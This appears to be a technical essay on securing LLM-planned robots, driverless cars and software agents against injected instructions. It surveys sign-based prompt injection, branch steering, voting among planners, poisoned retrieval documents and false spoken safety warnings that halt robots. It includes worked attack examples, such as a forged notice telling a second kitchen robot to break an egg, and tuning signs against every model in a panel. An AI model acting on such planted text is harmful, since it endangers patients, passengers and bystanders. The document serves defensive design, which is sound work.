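Burbano and colleagues, who redirected a robot car with printed signs, object that authentication works only with a closed, well-defined set of trusted people. A household can tell its smart speaker whom to obey, but a car on a public street has to respond to strangers, such as the flaggers who direct traffic past roadworks.

This objection is serious because ignoring a flagger can be as dangerous as obeying an impostor. The lane ahead may contain an open trench or oncoming traffic. Giving every flagger a digital key wouldn't solve the problem, because the next person to stop the car might be a firefighter or a resident who has just seen a bridge collapse. In a disaster, the people with the most urgent information may have no credentials, and the network needed to check credentials may be down.

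The wording of an instruction isn't enough to decide whether to follow it either. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three "TURN RIGHT" signs. One leads a car round a roadblock, another concerns parking, and the third would send the car off a cliff.

Chang and colleagues tested seven models with helpful and misleading messages in pictures. Without a defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading messages but only 3.7% of the helpful ones. GPT-4o followed 65% of the helpful messages and 8% of the misleading ones. The researchers then added one model to extract the text and another to judge whether the planner should act on it. With this defence, GPT-5 followed 97% of the helpful messages and still none of the misleading ones, but DeepSeek's rate for helpful messages rose only to 38%.

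A judge of this kind would be useful on a street, but its task was easier than the one in the hospital. The researchers' misleading messages included an order to throw a credit card in the bin, which looks wrong in itself. The notice about Station 101 reads the same whether it is true or false, so a judge that sees only its text and the corridor can't determine whether the notice is true.

### Letting strangers change the manoeuvre but not the destination

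One reply to the objection is that strangers on the road rarely need authority over the whole trip. Caltrans' *Flagger Control* (2026), California's official rules for flaggers, gives signals only for stopping traffic, letting it proceed, and alerting or slowing it, none of which changes a passenger's destination.

A car could therefore have different rules for who can change each field. Anyone who appears to be directing traffic could make it stop or slow down, but only the passenger or operator could change the destination. An impostor with a paddle could still delay the car, but couldn't send its passenger to another address.

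"Proceed" is harder because it grants a permission. At roadworks, it may mean driving in the lane that normally carries oncoming traffic. The system could allow the car to use that lane only until it passes the roadworks, at low speed and with its collision checks still running. The car could also look for the advance warning signs that California requires before a flagger station.

An attacker could put up those signs too, and California waives them in emergencies, when a car most needs to respond to strangers. The rule therefore can't be absolute. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a machine has to judge whether an instruction suits its state, surroundings and mission. Rules about an instruction's source don't replace that judgement, but they limit the damage when it is wrong.

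They also don't cover a stranger whose message is relevant to the destination. If a firefighter says the street the passenger wants to reach is on fire, the car can stop or turn back, but it needs someone's authority to go elsewhere.

### Alternatives approved in advance

An operator can supply some of that authority beforehand. AuthGuard-R lets a signed order include alternatives, such as "Station 101, or Station 102 if 101 has closed". This helps when the closure is genuine, but it restores some of the notice's influence, because a forged one could send the robot to 102.

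Software agents have the same weakness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an attack called branch steering, in which the attacker uses false information to make the agent choose a harmful branch already in its plan, but can't add a step to that plan. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that such attacks succeeded in 87.8% of 74 cases against an agent whose plan was fixed in advance.

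Their defence, COBRA, sets limits for each branch before the agent reads any outside content. For a payment, it might fix the recipient and the amount. The limits change whenever the agent enters another branch, so permissions can't carry over from an earlier branch. If the user's permission depends on a fact that only an untrusted source can supply, COBRA asks the user before the plan begins. COBRA reduced the attack success rate to 0% on the researchers' benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness on ordinary tasks.

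COBRA ensures that the chosen branch stays within its limits, but it doesn't check whether the condition for that branch is true. A forged notice could therefore still send the hospital robot to Station 102 against the operator's wishes, but never to 103. The operator should list only alternatives that would be acceptable even if the notice were false. Another staffed nurse station might be acceptable for routine supplies but not for a drug that one patient needs immediately.

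### Asking a person

The robot can ask the operator about anything the order doesn't cover. Driverless taxis already do something similar, and their record shows two ways it can fail.

People can give the wrong answer. According to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered "No", which led the car to drive past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its vehicles the month before, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes.

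People can also get too many questions at once. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in a day, sometimes asking a person for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the spike in requests created a backlog and that the delays added to congestion.

In a hypothetical hospital, 20 robots each ask two questions an hour, and one operator spends a minute answering each question, for a total of 40 minutes of work an hour. If a forged notice in the main corridor doubles the number of questions, the total rises to 80 minutes, and the operator falls further behind the longer the notice stays up.

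Costa and colleagues add that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without checking them. If an operator does this, the attacker's text becomes a validly signed order. The request should therefore show that the new destination came from a notice, and the operator should check with the ward before signing.

### When the notice is true

If Station 101 really has closed, AuthGuard-R still rejects the trip to 103, because accuracy doesn't make the notice more authoritative. The robot stops and asks the operator, who signs a new version of the order, and the old version becomes invalid. If nobody answers, the medicine arrives late or not at all.

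Better software can't remove this drawback entirely. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes the same problem for software agents. If a value appears only in untrusted content, the agent has nothing trusted to check it against. It can safely report the value but not act on it, so a protected agent fails some tasks that an unprotected one completes.

In most hospitals, genuine notices probably far outnumber forged ones, so most of the delays would affect legitimate changes of plan. Staff can avoid many of these delays by updating the robots' orders when they close a station, so that the signed change arrives before a camera reads the notice.

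## Several planners voting on one instruction

If nobody answers the hospital robot's question about Station 101, the medicine stays in the corridor. A designer might instead give the robot several planners and have it follow the majority, hoping that a notice that fools one language model won't fool two others.

Computer scientists and control engineers have proved how many members of a group can send false information without making the group fail. Their proofs assume a limit on the number of such members, which is hard to justify when every planner reads the same sign, because one instruction on it could mislead them all.

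### How many liars a group can tolerate

A majority vote on a shared value needs more than 2*f* sources to withstand *f* false ones, which is why the drone needed three position sensors to withstand one false one. Chong, Sandberg and Hespanha (2020), in *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks*, prove that more than 2*f* sensors are also enough for machines with nonlinear equations of motion, provided that the state can still be estimated reliably from the sensors left after removing any 2*f*.

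The group has to be larger if its members rely on each other's reports, because a liar can then tell different members different things. Lamport and colleagues prove that without signatures, agreement requires at least 3*f* + 1 participants to tolerate *f* liars. A dispatcher and two robots, A and B, show why three participants aren't enough to tolerate one liar. The dispatcher sends A to Station 101, but B reports receiving an order for Station 103. Either B is lying or the dispatcher gave the two robots different orders. A can't tell which, so it has to obey the dispatcher, who may be honest. B reasons the same way. If the dispatcher is the liar, A goes to 101 and B goes to 103, so the two honest robots fail to agree.

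With a third robot, C, each robot has the version of the order it received and the two versions the others report. If B lies, A and C each still have two honest versions out of three. If the dispatcher lies, all three robots have the same three versions, so they reach the same answer if they all apply the same fixed rule.

Digital signatures remove the need for the extra participants. B can't forge the dispatcher's signature, so two conflicting signed orders prove that the dispatcher lied. Lamport and colleagues show that the honest participants can then agree no matter how many of the others lie.

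But agreement doesn't make the order right. If a forged notice has misled an honest dispatcher, all the robots go to Station 103 together.

Some designs for language models use the smaller threshold. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a model's errors as "incorrect but not adversarial", so 2*f* + 1 agents are enough. This is reasonable for a model that makes occasional mistakes, but an attacker who writes the text the models read can choose their errors.

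Tests of language models in these roles have had very different results. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of models tried to settle on a common number by exchanging proposals, and a single Byzantine agent made their success rate collapse. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups solving school mathematics problems mostly kept their consensus with up to six malicious members, 85.7% of the group. The second result doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers the worst possible liars and not just the ones in a test. The task may explain much of the difference. An agent can check a mathematics answer by solving the problem itself, but it has nothing to check a proposed number against when any number would do. A planner also can't work out by reasoning whether Station 101 has closed.

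### Discarding extreme values

When members of a group must agree on a quantity such as a speed, they can limit a liar's influence without knowing who is lying. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) designed a method that needs only the values each member receives from its neighbours. *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems* lists the steps. If at most *F* neighbours may be lying, a member discards up to *F* of the values above its own and up to *F* of those below. It then averages the rest with its own value, and every member repeats the process.

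Suppose a robot's planned speed is 0.8 metres per second, its neighbours report 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 5.0, and *F* is 1. The robot discards 5.0 and 0.7 and averages 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which gives 0.9.

A lying neighbour can avoid having its value discarded by reporting a less extreme one, but then it does little harm. If a robot keeps a false value higher than its own, it has discarded *F* values at least as high. At most *F* neighbours are lying, and one of them sent the value the robot kept, so at least one discarded value came from an honest neighbour. The false value is therefore no higher than an honest one. The same argument works for low values, so the agreed speed always stays within the range the honest robots started with.

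The robots also need enough connections to one another to reach agreement. Suppose three robots in the east wing propose a speed of 0.5 metres per second and three in the west wing propose 1.0. If each receives reports from both other robots in its own wing but only one in the other, it discards the only report from the other wing as extreme, and the wings never agree. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore require that, for any two separate groups in the network, enough robots have enough neighbours outside their own group.

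*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts this method to language models. Each agent judges for itself how much to trust the others' answers, because a malicious agent could misreport its own confidence.

The method suits speeds and arrival times better than destinations, because averaging stations 101 and 103 gives station 102, which no robot proposed. The guarantee also depends on the honest robots' starting values. If they have all read a forged sign that raises the speed limit to 3 metres per second, then 3 counts as an honest value and the method will preserve it.

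### Three planners and one hostile note

In Samarakoon and colleagues' sorting tests, GPT-4o followed hostile notes in 27% of trials, Gemini in 29.4% and Qwen in 5%. These rates can be used to estimate what a vote would achieve.

Suppose first that a note fools each of three planners with probability *p* = 0.27, and that the planners fail independently. The attacker wins the vote if the note fools two or three of them:

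3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.160 + 0.020 ≈ 0.18

Voting would therefore cut the failure rate from 27% to about 18%. This modest improvement takes three times as much computation and disappears if the planners always fail together.

If the three planners failed independently at their measured rates, a majority vote would fail about 10% of the time. Most of this (7.5 percentage points) comes from cases in which the note fools GPT-4o and Gemini, and they outvote Qwen. Qwen, the best of the three, would fail only 5% of the time alone, so the vote would about double the risk.

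| | Three planners at 27% | Planners at 27%, 29.4% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Best planner alone | 27% | 5% |
| Majority, independent failures | 18% | 10% |
| Majority, overlapping failures | 27% | 27% |

The last row covers the case where any note that fools one planner also fools every less resistant one. The majority then fails exactly as often as the middle planner.

An attacker would choose the strongest note, and the strongest one from Samarakoon and colleagues succeeded 80% of the time on average. Voting among equally good planners helps only when each is right more than half the time. If a note fools each of three planners 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time.

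Voting can look better than it is when some notes are strong and others weak. Suppose 30% of notes fool each planner 90% of the time and the rest never work. Each planner is again fooled 27% of the time on average, but a majority is fooled about 29% of the time, even though the planners judge each note independently.

### A common cause has no limit

An attacker who spoofs sensors usually has to do extra work for each one, which gives the designer some reason to assume a limit on *f*. But the same sign can reach every planner, so attacking a robot with seven planners takes no more signs than attacking one with three. A sufficiently persuasive sign may fool all seven, in which case adding planners increases the number of compromised votes along with the total.

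*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes panels of language models that check changes to cloud computing systems. It calls the independence assumption behind the 3*f* + 1 rule "unsafe" for such panels. Its threat model includes hostile text aimed at the checkers, because they have to read a proposal to judge it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the classical theory assumes a fixed, known number of faulty participants, while a compromise can spread from one language-model agent to another.

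Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models, when they proposed having separate teams write versions of a critical program and letting the versions vote. They assumed that the teams would make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

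In a million tests, six programs never failed and every other program was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers.

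Knight and Leveson caution that they studied only one small program, and that voting may still be useful even if it is less reliable than the theory predicts. They attribute the shared mistakes to some parts of a problem being hard for everybody, which suggests that hiring another team won't help much. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to reduce such failures.

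Language models also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli expresses the overlap as an effective number of votes:

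effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models, which was 0.391. Nine models were therefore equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%.

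Pairwise correlations between models can still understate the risk. Chen (2026) notes in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if every model gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed together on 5.2%, about two and a half times the share that their pairwise correlations would suggest. That figure is based on only 17 problems, so it is imprecise. Even so, a designer should show every planner the same hostile notes and count how often they all fail, since their separate failure rates wouldn't reveal how often they fail together.

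Using better models as planners may not make the vote more reliable. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong.

The models made all of these mistakes on ordinary questions that nobody had chosen to make them fail. An attacker can do worse by choosing inputs for that purpose. In Burbano and colleagues' experiments, the attacker tested signs on the target model in advance. Against a panel, an attacker could test each sign on every model and keep only the signs whose instructions win the vote.

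One way to allow for shared failures is to require all the planners to agree before the robot acts. Knight and Leveson mention a railway signalling system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. However strongly the failures are correlated, misdirecting a unanimous panel is at least as hard as misdirecting its most resistant member, because that planner has to agree too. With the measured rates, the attacker would succeed at most 5% of the time, or about 0.4% if failures were independent. But if they were independent, the planners would disagree in about half of all attacks, and each disagreement would stop the robot.

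### Instructions that spread between robots

An injected instruction can also affect robots that never saw it. Nagaraja and colleagues tested this in their simulated kitchen, where two or three robots had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. GPT-4o-mini received every robot's observations in a single query, always in the same order, and returned the next action for each robot. The researchers added a false notice to one robot's observations, which described a mug and an egg as contaminated and included an instruction to break both.

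The robots in this system share a planner instead of voting, so the system shows what happens when text that reached one robot becomes part of every robot's input. The researchers ran each attack five times.

| Robot with the notice | Other robots that acted on it |
|---|---|
| First of two | Second robot, in 5 of 5 runs |
| Second of two | None |
| First of three | Second robot in 3 of 5 runs, third in 3 of 5 |
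| Last of three | None |

When the first of two robots had the notice, the planner assigned most of the hostile actions to the second, which averaged 2.0 per run compared with 0.6 for the first. A monitor that looked only for misbehaving robots would have flagged the second robot, even though the first had the notice.

Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that the order matters because the model has already chosen the first robot's action when it reaches the second robot's notice. This is doubtful, because a language model reads the whole prompt before it starts its answer. The pattern is clear in these runs, but without a better explanation, a designer shouldn't rely on putting the least trusted robot last.

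The researchers then gave each robot its own query, containing only that robot's observations. In a new comparison with the notice in the first robot's input, the second robot acted on it in three of five runs with a shared query and in none with separate queries. The attack success rate for the robot team, measured here as the share of the two objects broken, fell from 90% to 50%, and no further because the first robot still obeyed the notice in its own input. When both robots had the notice, the second robot acted on it every time, whether the queries were shared or separate. Three planners that photograph the same sign are in the same position, because each has the instruction in its own input.

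Separate queries didn't fully isolate the robots either, because they still shared a memory and a list of subtasks. Nagaraja and colleagues tried 12 more elaborate notices. The first 11 got hostile text into the shared list or memory, but the second robot kept to its assigned task. The twelfth said that the egg was contaminating the bread and lettuce, which made breaking it seem like part of protecting the food. In five runs with this notice, the false claim entered the shared memory every time and appeared in the second robot's stated reasons four times. In one run, the second robot broke the egg after finishing its own task.

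The samples are small, and no failures in five runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45%. The second robot's rate with a shared query was 100% in one set of five runs and 60% in another set under the same conditions. All the results come from one model in one kitchen, and the researchers typed the notice into the robot's observations, so no camera had to read it.

### Judging each document separately

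Separate queries can give an actual guarantee if the text comes from many sources and an attacker controls only a few. Researchers have worked this out for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. Normally, the model reads all the documents together, so one malicious document can change the whole answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe a defence called RobustRAG that works as follows:

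1. It divides the documents into groups, with no document in more than one group.
2. The model answers the question from each group separately. If a group contains nothing relevant, the model answers "I don't know" and the group drops out.
3. A program extracts keywords from the answers and counts each keyword at most once per answer.
4. The model writes a final answer from the most frequent keywords, without seeing the documents again.

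A malicious document can therefore corrupt only one group's answer and add at most one to any count, however persuasive it is.

In a multiple-choice question with one document per group, the right answer is certain to win if its lead among the answers from the other documents is greater than the number of documents the attacker controls. Suppose the attacker controls one of ten documents. If the answers from the other nine are six to three for the right answer, the attacker can only make it six to four. If they are five to four, the attacker can force a tie, so there is no guarantee.

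RobustRAG reduced the success rate of known attacks from over 90% to about 10%. On one set of questions about current events, it answered 71% correctly without an attack, and Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 38% whatever a single malicious document contained. They could guarantee none for ordinary RAG. This guarantee resembles the bounds on false sensors because it holds for any text the attacker might write. It also depends on a cap on the number of malicious documents, and the experiments mostly assumed one in ten. A newer method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), uses a similar default of one poisoned text in eight.

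Xiang and colleagues justify a small cap by noting that an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results of a trusted search engine. They also require that useful honest documents outnumber malicious ones. A hospital corridor meets neither condition. No search engine screens the signs on the wall, so the attacker can put up ten copies of the forged notice. Most of what the robot's camera sees has nothing to do with Station 101, so those pictures would drop out and the notice might supply the only vote.

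### Separate channels for the same fact

Redundancy is more useful if the designer counts independent sources instead of planners or notices. To find out whether Station 101 has closed, the robot could read the notice, query the ward's computer and check whether a nurse has logged in at the station. If it requires two of the three to agree, fake notices alone can't convince it that the station has closed. The attacker would also have to break into the ward's computer or interfere with the login system, so the designer again has a reason to assume that *f* is at most one.

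He and Yu's panel gets some of its diversity this way. Its members use different models and may have access to different records. They also have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some can veto a change. In tests based on 500 cloud-computing scenarios, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model. These results leave out ambiguous scenarios, and He and Yu don't claim that the panel proves a change is safe. The panel's typical delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds would be acceptable for choosing a nurse station, but a car at 15 metres per second would travel 22 to 62 metres in that time.

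The channels have to be separate all the way back to the original observation. If a porter reads the forged notice and updates the ward's computer, the robot has two reports from the same source, and the attacker wins the vote.

Separate channels could also make it safer for an operator to approve alternatives in advance. For example, a signed order might permit delivery to Station 102 only if two named channels confirm that Station 101 has closed. The vote would then decide only whether Station 101 has closed.

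## False safety warnings that stop a robot

If the hospital robot can't tell from its channels whether Station 101 has closed, it stops and waits for somebody. Most of the other defences also stop the machine. The drone's filter commands zero velocity when no command is safe, the fallback controller brakes, and the authorization gate holds the robot until the operator signs a new order. An attacker who only wants to delay the medicine can therefore trigger one of these defences instead of defeating it.

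### A few words in the audio transcript

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable, usually by flooding it with traffic. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026), Jonathan Steinberg and Oren Gal test a version that needs only a short, plausible safety alert. The planner treats the alert as real, so it halts.

The researchers simulated a home robot controlled by one of four vision-language models. At each decision, the model received a picture of the scene, its task, the conversation so far and a transcript of the microphone's audio. It then chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, stopping or alerting a person. They added warnings of a few words to the transcript, some of which were orders to stop and others reports of hazards.

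They also wrote seven versions of the model's standing instructions. One told the model to trust audio, and the others added defences, such as distrusting all audio, obeying only registered voices or checking each warning against the picture. They counted stops and also measured a disruption success rate, the share of trials in which the model stopped, raised a false alert or merely acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. The table gives results for the five most effective warnings.

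| Model | Stopped, audio trusted | Stopped, audio distrusted | Any disruption, audio trusted | Any disruption, audio distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.4% | 1.7% | 70.4% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45.0% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.0% | 10.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% |

Across all 15 warnings, the undefended models stopped less often, in 9.6% to 40.4% of trials. Without a warning they stopped in under 0.5%.

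Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption without removing it. In their clearest example, Qwen was told to distrust audio and rarely stopped, but in 88% of trials it spent its turn replying that it had heard the warning and would ignore it. Each reply takes the place of one useful action, so a robot that hears a warning at every step gets nothing done. A rule that required several warnings within five seconds had a similar effect on Gemini, which never stopped but was still disrupted in 39% of trials.

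The conclusion is too strong for some of the other results. Distrusting audio cut Gemini's total disruption from 77% to 5%. Qwen's 98% is only 31.5 percentage points above its rate with no attack, so the defence itself caused most of that disruption. The measure also counts a one-line reply the same as a complete halt. It counts calling a person as a failure, although that may be the right response to a report of smoke.

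Longer conversations support the conclusion better. Over four turns, Gemini with the same defence never stopped, but 30.7% of attacked turns were still unproductive.

Two or three different warnings usually stopped the robot more often than the same warning repeated. With three different warnings, Gemini's stop rate rose to 98.3%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency, which is how safety engineers want real alarms to work. But all the warnings came through one microphone, so they were no more independent than three planners that have read the same notice.

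Safety training doesn't seem to cause these stops. A version of Qwen with that training largely removed stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary version. All of these trials tested decisions in simulation, so they don't show how long a real robot would stand still.

### Why a filter also removes genuine warnings

Tuning an ordinary anomaly detector to miss fewer attacks makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose a position check has normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and an attacker adds 3 metres to the reading. The alarm sounds when the reading is too high by more than a threshold.

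| Standard deviation | Threshold | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 m | 16% | 2% |
| 1 m | 2 m | 2% | 16% |
| 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other, but a better sensor reduces both.

A forged warning can use exactly the same words as a genuine one. A filter that receives only the words must treat both alike, so if it ignores 90% of forged warnings, it also ignores 90% of genuine ones. Adjusting the threshold or using a better language model won't help. In Steinberg and Gal's tests, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards when told to distrust audio. GPT-5 Nano, which the attack stopped least often, responded to 0.6%.

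The filter needs information from a source other than the warning itself. Across all the tests, a false report of a spill on the floor stopped the robot in 2.4% of trials, and a false report of an overheating motor stopped it in 10.9%. Steinberg and Gal attribute the difference to the camera, which can show a dry floor but not a motor's temperature. A temperature sensor in the motor would show whether it was overheating. Telling the model to obey only registered voices did little, because a transcript doesn't contain the voice. The system has to check the voice before it converts the speech to text. Steinberg and Gal recommend defences of this kind but did not test any.

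Some warnings will remain that no sensor can confirm in time. Let *p* be the probability that such a warning is genuine, *H* the harm from ignoring a genuine one and *C* the cost of an unnecessary stop. Stopping is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If ignoring a genuine warning is a thousand times worse than stopping unnecessarily, the robot should stop even if 99 warnings out of 100 are forged. A robot that halts for a false alarm may therefore be making the right decision, and its designer can do more by making each stop less harmful than by making the robot require stronger evidence before it stops. This reasoning fails when an unnecessary stop also does great harm.

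### When standing still is dangerous

The black-box version of Simplex accepts a sequence of commands only if the machine would stay safe while repeating the last command indefinitely. For many machines, that command is to stand still, and whether standing still passes this check depends on what the designer included in the state.

A drone uses up its battery even when it hovers in place. If it can fly for 20 minutes, has already flown for 8 and needs 8 to get home, it can hover for at most 4 minutes, assuming that hovering uses as much power as flying. A false warning that makes it hover for 5 minutes could cause it to run out of power before it gets home. If the state includes the battery level, hovering is safe only until the drone has just enough charge left to return.

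At a level crossing, where a car stops matters more than when. Suppose a car approaches at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If the warning lights start when it is at least 10 metres from the near barrier, it should stop. If it is closer, it should keep going. Suppose also that the far side is 15 metres past the near barrier and the car is 5 metres long. The car then has to travel at most 30 metres to clear the crossing, which takes 3 seconds. If the train is still 20 seconds away, the car has a safe action at every point, but braking is that action only while the car can still stop before the barrier.

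A driverless Waymo car stopped in the wrong place at a railway crossing in Austin, Texas, on 7 March 2026. ABC News' *Waymo vehicle stops inside railway crossing gate* (2026) shows the car, with no passengers on board, between the gate and the tracks as a train went past. The crossing lights were real, so no false warning was involved. MotorBiscuit's *Waymo Pauses Railroad Crossings After Heart-Stopping Texas Train Near-Miss* cites a company statement that the car made "a controlled stop" more than 2.5 metres before the tracks after the lights came on. Waymo temporarily restricted its cars' use of similar crossings. In November 2026, another Waymo car reportedly stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego, then backed through a lowered gate, according to AI Incident Database's *Light-rail systems*.

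A stopped car can also endanger people outside it. Six days before the crossing incident, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in downtown Austin, and a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes the car standing sideways across the road, partway through a U-turn. CarPro reports that Waymo said the car had met a blocked road, begun to turn round and then yielded to emergency vehicles. Yielding is normally correct, but this car did it in the ambulance's path. This incident didn't involve an injected instruction either.

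The ambulance took another route. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a police officer drove the car into a nearby garage within two minutes of arriving, and that the emergency medical service found no significant effect on patient care. The outcome could easily have been worse if there had been no other route.

A July 2026 statement from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, titled *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, describes a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Some blocked ambulances and firefighters, while others drove into emergency scenes. Making cars less likely to stop would therefore reduce the blocking but cause more of them to drive into emergency scenes.

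### A place to wait, a time limit and a way to release the machine

A fallback should take the machine to a place where it can wait safely, which may not be where it is when the warning arrives. A car on a level crossing should clear the tracks first, and a hospital robot should leave the lift doorway. The designer can mark safe waiting places on a trusted map in advance. If a laser scanner detects a person directly ahead, the robot still has to brake at once, but an unconfirmed spoken warning could trigger the slower move to a waiting place.

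Waiting also needs a limit, like the drone's 4 minutes. When it expires, the machine should do something the designer chose beforehand, such as returning to base, rather than resume the planner's last request.

Somebody must also be able to release the machine sooner. This can fail even without an attacker. During the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars sent more requests for confirmation than its staff could answer promptly. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area that day between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stop where the car needs outside help to proceed. Waymo says ordinary congestion and other drivers caused some of these. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

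The other stops needed someone to attend in person. City officials said people had to move more than 60 cars by hand, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The city's emergency director told the same hearing that staff had called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

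Remote release can fail in the same conditions that stop many cars at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut also took down mobile networks, and warns that an earthquake or fire could leave hundreds of cars frozen. Stanford CIS adds that some of the stopped cars were blocking each other, so staff may have to release them in a particular order. An attacker who played the same false warning to a whole fleet could leave staff with a similar queue of cars to release.

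A person beside the vehicle needs to be able to move it without waiting for the company, as the officer in Austin could. New rules in Texas make operators plan for this by requiring an emergency response plan as well as a licence, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, and Wang reports that cars there can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking for confirmation. This should shorten the queue of requests, but a single forged message would remove this check from every car in the area. The message therefore needs stronger authentication than one that releases a single car.

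### Guaranteeing progress as well as safety

None of this amounts to a guarantee that the medicine arrives. In temporal logic, with G for "always" and F for "eventually", the hospital's two requirements are:

G (not touching a person)

F (medicine delivered)

A recording can prove that the robot broke the first requirement, because it shows the moment of contact. But however long the robot has been standing in the corridor, it might still deliver the medicine tomorrow, so no recording can prove that it broke the second. If the second requirement includes a deadline, such as delivery by 14:30, a recording up to that time can show whether the robot met it.

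A safety proof must show that the robot has a safe action at every step, and standing still is often safe. A proof of progress must also show that some quantity keeps shrinking, such as the distance left to Station 101, and an attacker who can stop the robot at will can prevent that indefinitely. The small helicopter in the restart experiments never crashed under attack, but it made no progress. To guarantee progress, a defence therefore has to limit how much delay the attacker can cause.

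Suppose the robot has 120 metres to go and normally drives at 1 metre per second. A spoken warning that no sensor confirms may stop it for 20 seconds. For the next 60 seconds, the robot drives at half speed and further unconfirmed warnings don't stop it. Under constant attack it covers 30 metres every 80 seconds, so the trip takes

(120 / 30) × 80 = 320 seconds

instead of 120. The attacker can more than double the journey time but can't delay the robot by more than 3 minutes and 20 seconds, whatever the warnings say.

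The drawback of this limit is that, during the slow minute, the robot would ignore a genuine shout about a hazard its sensors can't detect, such as a wet floor. Its laser scanner and emergency button would still work, and at half a metre per second it needs only about 13 centimetres to stop if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The limit also assumes a clear corridor, because no rule about warnings will help if the attacker blocks the corridor with a trolley.

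The timer has to run outside the language model, and the navigation software should keep following the authorized route while the model handles the warning. Otherwise, a planner that responds to every warning, as Qwen did, could delay the robot without ordering a stop. A separate monitor can detect this delay by checking whether the remaining distance is falling.

The robot can also use the worst case to decide when to ask for help. If it has 120 metres left at 14:20, it will arrive before 14:30 even under constant attack. If it is still that far away at 14:25, it might not, so it should call a porter while there is time to carry the medicine by hand.
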